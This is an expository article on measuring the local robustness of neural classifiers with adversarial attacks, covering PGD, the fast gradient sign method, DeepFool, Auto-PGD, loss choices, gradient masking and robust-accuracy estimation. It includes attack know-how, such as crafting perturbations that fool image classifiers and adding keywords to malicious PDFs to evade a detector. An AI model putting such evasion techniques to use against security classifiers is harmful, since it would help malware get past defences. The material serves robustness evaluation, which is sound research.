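# Projected gradient descent and minimum-norm attacks as measures of the local robustness of neural classifiers

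## What local robustness is and how an attack measures it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as pictures of handwritten digits into the ten digits, or files into malicious and harmless ones. It is locally robust at a particular input if it assigns the same class to every input within a given distance. Neural networks that classify ordinary images very well often lack this property. A change to the pixels that a person can barely see may turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the search for it an attack.

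Most measurements of local robustness use one of two kinds of attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change within a size limit fixed in advance, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest harmful change. The vocabulary comes from computer security, where someone may be tampering with the inputs, but the measurement is useful even without an opponent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the fault. A directed search for the worst case can be much more likely to find it.

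### Logits, the margin and the input gradient

The input to a neural classifier is a list x of d numbers. For an image these are the pixel values, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, f₁(x), …, f_C(x). These scores are its logits, and its decision is the class with the highest one. When y is the true class, the logit margin is

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

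The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, so an attacker tries to push it below zero. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) uses the margin as the attack's objective. Other attacks use the training loss L(x, y), typically the cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class.

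The input gradient ∇m(x), a list of d partial derivatives, determines the direction of the push. Each entry is the rate at which the margin changes with one coordinate of the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, also computes this list in a single backward pass. A short enough step against the gradient lowers the margin faster than any other step of the same Euclidean length.

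Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read outputs. Evaluators normally grant the attacker white-box access, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues add that robustness against a fully informed attacker implies robustness against an uninformed one, but not the reverse. An attack's computation is usually measured in queries, each of which is one forward or one backward pass through the model.

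### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is the change that an attack adds to the input. The result, x + δ, must itself be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For p ≥ 1 the ℓp norm of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The ℓ1 norm sums the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is their Euclidean length. As p grows, the formula approaches the largest absolute change, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 "norm", as nearly everyone calls it, counts the changed coordinates. It is not strictly a norm, as Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) note in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*. Doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but it leaves the count unchanged.

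The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. Suppose every pixel of a 784-pixel grey image changes by 0.1. This perturbation has size 0.1 under ℓ∞, 2.8 under ℓ2, 78.4 under ℓ1 and 784 under ℓ0. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 under all four. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ0 limit of 1 allows only the second.

None of the four measures resemblance faithfully. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp setting "highly limited", but argue that it is precise enough for principled work and that a classifier that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. The setting also assumes that a small perturbation does not change the true class, and what counts as small depends on the data.

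Most experiments use one of three image sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 grey pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, usually with a thousand classes. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes is 0.88 in MNIST and 0.27 in CIFAR-10. The usual perturbation limits, 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST and up to 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10, are well below these distances.

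### Minimum distance and robust accuracy

The minimum distance at x is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err:

$$d_p(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0,\ \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

It is zero if the classifier already errs on x. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at a point as this kind of distance, under ℓ2. To describe a classifier over a whole test set of N inputs, an evaluator picks a radius ε, the largest perturbation size allowed, and computes the robust accuracy. In the form that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it is

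$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[d_p(x_i) > \varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as the radius grows. A plot of ρ against ε is a robustness curve, a term that Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer used in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). Risse and colleagues plot the share of errors instead, so their curves rise.

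### Two search problems

A fixed-radius attack takes ε as given and looks for the highest loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

If the classifier misclassifies the input the attack returns, it is not robust at x for that radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases both attack and defence on this problem. PGD approaches it by taking repeated gradient steps, moving after each one to the nearest point in the allowed set (a projection). The defence is adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training inputs and the training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss on the perturbed inputs.

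A minimum-norm attack needs no radius, because it tries to solve the problem that defines d_p(x). It yields a distance for each test input, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every radius, as Pintor and colleagues stress. A fixed-radius attack needs a separate run for each radius. For a neural network, both optimization problems are non-convex, so a search can stop at a point that no small step improves, although a better solution lies elsewhere.

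Either kind of attack can be untargeted, accepting any wrong class, or targeted, aiming at one specific wrong class. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year history of the field by Biggio and Roli, calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. Some attacks use a target only to guide the search. Scionis and colleagues, for example, aim some runs at a chosen class but count any misclassification that results.

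### A linear example

For a linear classifier the minimum distance has an exact formula. Take inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two classes with logits 3x₁ + 4x₂ and a constant 3. If the class with the variable logit is the true one, the margin is

$$m(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 3.$$

The margin equals 0.5 at the point (0.5, 0.5). Its gradient is w = (3, 4) everywhere, and the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, is a straight line.

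To reach that line, a perturbation has to change the margin by −0.5, so w·δ must equal −0.5. Hölder's inequality limits how much change a perturbation of a given size can buy: |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp. No perturbation smaller than |m(x)|/‖w‖_q can therefore reach the boundary. Risse and colleagues also write down, for each p, a perturbation of precisely that size that does reach it. Hence

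$$d_p(x) = \frac{|m(x)|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) traces the underlying geometry to Melachrinoudis (1997). The formula omits the requirement that coordinates lie between 0 and 1, which could lengthen the distance but does not matter at this point.

| Size of δ in | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Minimum distance | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
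| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 5 | 0.5/5 = 0.1 | (−0.06, −0.08) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 7 | 0.5/7 ≈ 0.0714 | (−0.0714, −0.0714) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | (0, −0.125) |
| ℓ0 | none | 1 coordinate | (0, −0.125) or (−0.167, 0) |

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) depicts the distance as the radius of the smallest ball around x that touches the boundary. The ball is a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1 it is a diamond that touches the line with one of its tips, which is why the smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. The dual-norm formula does not cover ℓ0, but here either coordinate can change enough on its own to cross the line.

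All these perturbations end on the line where the two logits are equal, so causing an error takes a slightly larger perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply their final perturbation by 1.02. With more than two classes, they compute the distance to the boundary with each of the other classes and take the smallest.

In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the ratio m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖_q only estimates the distance. Pintor and colleagues use this estimate to set the radius of their search until they find a first error.

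### Why the measurement is one-sided

A successful attack finds an input at a known distance from x that the classifier gets wrong, which anyone can verify by running the classifier on it. When an attack fails, there may be no misclassified input within the radius, or the search may have started in a bad direction or stopped too early. The failure alone is not enough to tell which.

In the linear example, an attack that alters only x₁ must lower it by about 0.167 to reach the boundary, which overstates the true ℓ2 distance of 0.1 by two thirds. With a radius of 0.15, the same attack finds no error, although errors begin just beyond 0.1.

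Any distance that an attack returns is thus an upper bound on the minimum distance, and robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A careless evaluation can therefore make a classifier look safer than it is, but never less safe. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. Lower bounds on the minimum distance have to come from proofs. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived certified lower bounds for individual inputs, which are distances within which no harmful perturbation exists.

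A successful attack shows that an input has an adversarial example, even if other attacks on that input fail. The results of several attacks should therefore be combined by keeping the worst result for each input. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, observed that many papers instead listed an error rate for each attack and took the highest. If ten attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the inputs, the highest error rate is 10%, even though every input has a known adversarial example.

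### The first gradient attacks

Biggio, Corona and colleagues described one of the earliest attacks of this type in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017). They lowered a classifier's score by gradient steps and projected the input back whenever it moved more than a maximum distance from the original. They sought the lowest score within that limit rather than the nearest error, because a slight shift of the decision threshold would undo an attack that only just crosses it. Their main test used malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier.

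Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same test. The paper attributes this to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero, so that the search stopped after a few steps for most files. Adding a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files let it evade the networks far more often. The literature thus contained an overestimate of robustness, and its correction, from the start. The general problem, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack although harmful perturbations exist, is now called gradient masking. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator redesigns for the defence under test.

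Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and posed the minimum-norm problem for deep image classifiers. The problem is to find the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They solved it approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and succeeded on every image they tried. One small MNIST network lost all its accuracy on the training images at an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, an ℓ2 size of about 1.6. Random noise of nearly twice that size caused it no errors, which is a strong reason to search for adversarial perturbations rather than only sample random ones. Many of the examples also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data.

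L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. The targeted version subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target class's loss, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. In the linear example the step is (−ε, −ε), which lowers the margin by 7ε and gives the exact ℓ∞ answer. The argument for using the step on networks was that they behave linearly enough for it to work on them too. In a linear model with n inputs and an average absolute weight a, the step shifts the score by εan. That shift grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ size stays at ε, so invisible changes to many pixels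 add up to a large change in the score.

The results supported them. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of a linear classifier distinguishing threes from sevens in MNIST rose from 1.6% to 99%, and a neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. The step also required little enough computation to use in adversarial training, which reduced the network's error rate on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That improvement is hard to interpret because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Carlini and colleagues warn against such tests, and against using the sign method as the only attack in any evaluation, because it was not designed to be a strong attack.

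Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much the sign method overestimates robustness by comparing it with DeepFool, their own multi-step attack. For the sign method, they used the smallest ε that caused 90% errors. On an MNIST network, the average perturbation relative to the image's ℓ2 norm was 1.0 for the sign method and 0.2 for DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it was 0.047 for the sign method and 0.0019 for DeepFool. Part of the gap arises because they measured both attacks in ℓ2, while the sign method suits ℓ∞, and because they used one ε for all images. Even so, an evaluator with only the sign method would have overestimated GoogLeNet's ℓ2 robustness by a factor of about 25.

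Increasing the radius ε does not make the single-step attack reliable. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates on ImageNet of about 63–69% for every ε between 2 and 32, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not reach a 100% error rate on some data sets, however large they made ε. A ball of radius 32 contains every error that a ball of radius 2 contains and many more, so the nearly constant rate reflects the limits of the single step rather than the robustness of the network.

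## Projected gradient descent within a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a loss whose slope changes along the way. Mądry and colleagues present it as a way to solve half of a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, S for the set of allowed perturbations, and 𝔼 for the average over the data. Problems of this form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions around 1940. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, and the inner maximisation is the fixed-radius attack. Evaluating a trained network requires solving only the inner maximisation.

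A small enough inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed perturbation causes an error, but PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum. Each step has the form

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t + s_t\big), \qquad g_t = \nabla_x L(x+\delta_t,\,y),$$

where s_t is a step chosen from the gradient g_t and Π_S is the projection onto the allowed set. The loss rises along the way. The word "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss.

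### Steps and projections in the two norms

Over a short step s, the loss changes by roughly g·s. The steepest step of size α therefore maximises g·s subject to ‖s‖_p ≤ α, and its form depends on the norm.

Under ℓ∞, every coordinate may move by α regardless of what the others do. The best choice is to move each of them by the full α, in the direction of its own partial derivative. Under ℓ2, the coordinates share one budget, and g·s is largest when s is parallel to g. This gives

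$$s_\infty = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad s_2 = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The predicted gains are α‖g‖₁ and α‖g‖₂, which are the most that Hölder's inequality allows.

For both norms, the projection measures nearness by Euclidean distance. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so each coordinate has its own nearest value, which clipping to the interval from −ε to ε finds. For the ℓ2 ball, the nearest point lies on the straight line back to the centre:

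$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \min(\max(\delta_i,-\varepsilon),\,\varepsilon), \qquad \Pi_2(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big).$$

By the triangle inequality, every point of the ℓ2 ball is at least ‖δ‖₂ − ε away from δ, and the rescaled point is exactly that far away.

The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Under ℓ∞ this only tightens the box, so that pixel i lies between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(1, xᵢ + ε), and one clipping operation enforces both limits. Under ℓ2 the allowed set is the part of the ball where every pixel is between 0 and 1. An attack can rescale the perturbation and then clip the pixels, or clip and then rescale. Either order produces a valid image, because both operations only move pixels towards their original values, but neither always produces the valid image nearest to the proposed one. Suppose two pixels are at 1 and 0.5, the radius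 is 0.3, and a step proposes to raise both by 0.4. Rescaling gives a perturbation of (0.212, 0.212), and clipping then removes the first change, which leaves (0, 0.212). The nearest valid perturbation is (0, 0.3), so this order leaves part of the radius unused.

Leaving out the normalisation can greatly weaken the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an ℓ∞ attack whose code did not take the sign of the gradient. At a radius of 0.1, it succeeded on 8.5% of inputs when it maximised cross-entropy and on over 32% when it used the logit margin. These two losses usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other. The length of the cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude, so a step size that suits one point may be far too short at another, whereas the length of the margin's gradient tends to stay within a factor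 of ten. Taking the sign avoids this problem because the step no longer depends on the gradient's length.

### The linear example, step by step

In the linear example, the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 and the input is (0.5, 0.5). Each ℓ∞ attack step of 0.03 subtracts 0.03 from both coordinates, which lowers the margin by 7 × 0.03 = 0.21. The margin falls from 0.5 to 0.29 after one step and to 0.08 after two.

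The third step would move both coordinates to 0.09 below their starting values. With a radius of 0.08, the projection limits each decrease to 0.08, and the margin becomes 0.5 − 7 × 0.08 = −0.06, so the input is misclassified. With a radius of 0.07, each decrease is limited to 0.07 and the margin is 0.01. Further steps change nothing, since the search is at a corner of the box. The attack fails at this radius because no adversarial example exists within it, as the minimum ℓ∞ distance is about 0.0714.

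An ℓ2 attack moves along −(0.6, 0.8) instead. Each step of 0.04 lowers the margin by 0.2, so the first two steps bring it to 0.3 and then 0.1. If the radius is 0.11, the third step takes the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.12, and the projection shortens it to 0.11, which leaves the margin at −0.05.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A run of k steps of size α can change each coordinate by at most kα. In the example, two steps of 0.03 stop at a margin of 0.08 and find no error, although there is one within the radius of 0.08. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) documents this problem with cybersecurity classifiers. PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than the one-step sign method, and became stronger than it only with steps of 0.05 or more. The paper treats the problem as specific to normalised tabular data, but the limit of kα applies to any data. It recommends a step size of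 ε divided by the number of steps. This is the smallest size that lets the search reach the edge of the ball, and the search gets there only if every step goes in the same direction.

Mądry and colleagues allowed a greater total step length relative to the radius. For ε = 0.3 on MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01, and for ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, their hardest test took 20 steps of 2. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of 0.25ε from a random start, with three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each input. These settings are typical of recent work.

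Steps that are too long can also make PGD cycle. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that ℓ∞ PGD with a fixed step size often does this when it finds no error. Typically it jumps back and forth between two points on the boundary of the ball, one on each side of the best point. Each update depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path forever. Stopping at the first repeated point does not change the measured robust accuracy, and it saved up to 96% of the computation, depending on the network.

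The saving matters because the number of steps needed varies widely between images. On an undefended ImageNet network, at ε = 4/255 with a step size of ε/4, the median was three steps. Most successful attacks on defended networks also needed far fewer steps than the limit, but some images needed thousands, and nobody can tell beforehand which images will.

A random start places the first perturbation at a random point in the ball instead of at zero. Restarts repeat the whole run from new random points, and the attack succeeds if any run finds an error. Twenty restarts of 100 steps take 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes, or 4,000 queries per image. But different starting points may produce similar outputs. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) measured the average distance between a robust CIFAR-10 network's outputs at different starting points and found that it was only 0.38 for uniformly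 random points. The paper's alternative picks a random direction in output space and moves the input to shift the logits in that direction before PGD begins. This raised the average distance to 6.41, and each step takes about as much computation as a PGD step.

### Mądry's study of the loss surface

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reaches similar losses from different random starting points, even though the loss is non-concave and one would expect some runs to get stuck in poor local maxima. They made 20 runs from random points around each of several images, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a small number of steps. They also made 100,000 runs per image for five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses formed tight clusters with no outliers and were far lower on the adversarially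 trained networks.

The distances between the runs' end points were close to those expected between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were near 90°. The loss dipped along the line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so one step along that gradient could not have found them.

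From this they conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly better maxima. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand every such attack. They compared the idea to cryptography, which protects against opponents with limited computing time rather than against all opponents. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

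Ten images are a narrow basis for the claim, although 100,000 runs on each is a thorough search. More importantly, the conjecture is about the value of the loss, while robust accuracy counts errors. A cross-entropy loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means the true class has more than half the probability, so the classification is correct. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 means the true class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more. Between these values, the classification can be right or wrong, so the network can misclassify one of two maxima with nearly equal loss and classify the other correctly.

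On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a single run of 100 steps reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 91.8%, and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of more than 89%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20, which the paper rounds to 46%. Other settings lowered it only slightly more.

### How later attacks lowered the first accuracies

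Mądry's group invited others to attack its networks. The group's page *mnist challenge* (2017) lists white-box results for an MNIST network trained by the same method, again at ε = 0.3. These are some of the entries:

| Attack | Date of entry | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sign method | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
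| Logit difference, best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which runs PGD once for each wrong class and maximises that class's logit minus the true class's logit. It reduced the accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an accuracy of 44.04% for the same network under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and lists the previously reported accuracy as 47.04%.

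PGD with restarts therefore overestimated the robust accuracy by at least 1.6 percentage points on MNIST, and the earlier CIFAR-10 figure was about 3 points too high. For these two networks, the conjecture was accurate about the rough level of robustness but less accurate about which attack was strongest. MultiTargeted uses the same gradients as plain PGD and beats it with a different loss, while the output-diversified attack beats it with different starting points. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, also did better than 50 restarts of PGD.

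### Which loss to maximise

Write z₁, …, z_C for the logits and p_i for the probabilities that the network derives from them. The three most common choices are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y, \qquad -m = \max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The first is cross-entropy. The second is the negative of the logit margin, often known as the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. The third, the difference-of-logits ratio, is Croce and Hein's proposal, and it requires at least three classes.

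They designed the ratio to remove a weakness that multiplying all logits by a constant exposes. The multiplication does not affect any decision, but it affects two of the losses:

| Logits (true class first) | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Difference-of-logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.143 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10) | 0.000000002 | 20 | −0.5 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus the sum of p_i∇z_i over the other classes. As p_y approaches 1, all these factors shrink towards zero. If the first row is multiplied by 100 instead of 10, single-precision arithmetic rounds them to exactly zero. Taking the sign turns even a tiny gradient into a full-size step, but the sign of zero is zero, so this form of gradient masking stops PGD from moving.

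Croce and Hein used a published CIFAR-10 defence to show that the scale of the logits can make PGD on cross-entropy fail. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy. In their main evaluation, the network's ordinary accuracy was 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on cross-entropy and 41.16% under a targeted attack on the difference-of-logits ratio.

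Such extreme cases pull up the averages. Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best standard version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with the ratio. The margin and the ratio were nearly equal on average, but on individual networks the margin was up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. For networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

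The ranking can go the other way, as it does on Mądry's own networks. On the MNIST leaderboard, 100-step PGD left 92.52% accuracy with cross-entropy and 93.04% with the margin. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) likewise found the margin the most reliable single loss on average, but worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching from cross-entropy to another loss partway through a run made the attack stronger, lowering robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average with the margin and by 1.39 with the ratio. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposed a margin between probabilities rather than logits. The goal was a single attack strong and efficient enough to test ImageNet classifiers on a million images.

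### Why the highest loss need not be an error

Even a perfect search can fail if it maximises the wrong function. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that training losses are surrogates for the classification error. That error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, so it has no useful gradient, and a surrogate replaces it with a smooth function that lies above it. Minimising this upper bound makes sense in training because it pushes errors down too. Maximising it does not guarantee that an attacker will cause an error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at 0.

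An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can prefer a perturbation that causes no error to one that does. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The decision is still correct, and the cross-entropy is −log 0.11 ≈ 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. This one causes an error, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

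They also construct a linear classifier on which this happens. It has two input coordinates, which may be negative here, and the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the true class is the first. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at the perturbation (0, 0.8), where the loss is about 0.97. The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the classifier is still correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has a lower loss, about 0.92, but its logits are roughly (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier chooses the third class. Cross-entropy is higher here when both wrong logits are close to the true one than when one of them exceeds it.

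The maximum in the example is in the wrong place, but PGD might still find an error on its way there. A run that starts from the perturbation (0.6, 0) soon enters the region where the classifier predicts the third class, then drifts along the boundary to the harmless maximum. The attack reports this success only if it checks the intermediate points. Doldo and colleagues noted that the standard PGD implementations in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, do not check for errors during the run.

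Robey and colleagues' remedy is an attack named BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong class j, it maximises z_j − z_y within the allowed set, using an ordinary optimiser and projecting back into the set after each step. It then returns the perturbation with the highest value over all classes. They prove that if the highest attainable value is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and that otherwise no perturbation within the radius does. The proof holds for any network, but it assumes that the search finds the true maximum for every class, which gradient steps may fail to do.

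With 30 steps per class and no restarts, BETA estimated the robust accuracy of nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available. Its estimates were between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. A targeted version of Croce and Hein's attack, also with 30 steps, matched BETA on one network and was slightly stronger on the other eight. The benefit seems to come from comparing the true class with one wrong class at a time, which MultiTargeted had already done, rather than from anything particular to BETA. This approach needs one run per wrong class, which means nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet unless the attacker tries only the most promising classes.

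### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein also removed the need to choose a step size. They argue that with a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so more steps achieve little, and that the step size doesn't adjust when progress stalls. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a large step size, 2ε, and halves it whenever the search stops making good progress. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

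Each update first takes an ordinary projected step to a provisional point u. It then combines that step with the previous movement, which is known as momentum:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(u - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big).$$

In this formula, Π keeps the perturbed input within the allowed set. The momentum term keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are large.

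The decision whether to halve the step size falls at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. The next interval is 19% of the total, and each later one is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

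- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

The second condition detects cycles. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. A run therefore begins by exploring the ball widely and ends with small adjustments around the most promising point. With more total steps, the exploration lasts longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

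Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD on four robust networks, two of them Mądry's, using 1,000 test images for each. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with the same momentum as Auto-PGD and tried seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Auto-PGD reached a higher cross-entropy for every number of steps. This counts against a strict reading of Mądry's conjecture, since a first-order method found better maxima on the networks that motivated the conjecture. Across the 43 ℓ∞ networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the ratio loss. Average robust accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower under Auto-PGD than under the best single PGD version. Most of the networks on which Auto-PGD did not beat the best PGD version had gradient masking, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on those.

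Doldo and colleagues dispute the practical value of Auto-PGD, which in their tests often did no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes did worse. They report that on ImageNet, the robust accuracy measured with plain PGD is typically within one percentage point of that found by a full ensemble of attacks. They also stop a run early when it starts to cycle, which makes a limit of thousands of steps practical. The averages from both groups suggest that adaptive steps gain one or two percentage points, much less than changing the loss can gain on a network with vanishing gradients.

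### From a radius to a minimum distance

PGD tests whether an attack succeeds within one radius, but an evaluator can estimate the minimum distance by running it at several radii. *AttackBench* (2024) searches over the radius ε separately for each input. It doubles or halves ε until it has one value at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval where the attack fails at the lower end and succeeds at the upper end.

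In the linear example, ℓ∞ PGD fails at radius 0.04 and succeeds at 0.08. Testing successive midpoints, it fails at 0.06 and 0.07, succeeds at 0.075 and 0.0725, and fails at 0.07125. Each midpoint halves the interval, so these five reduce its width from 0.04 to 0.00125. The resulting estimate, 0.0725, is within 2% of the true distance, 0.0714.

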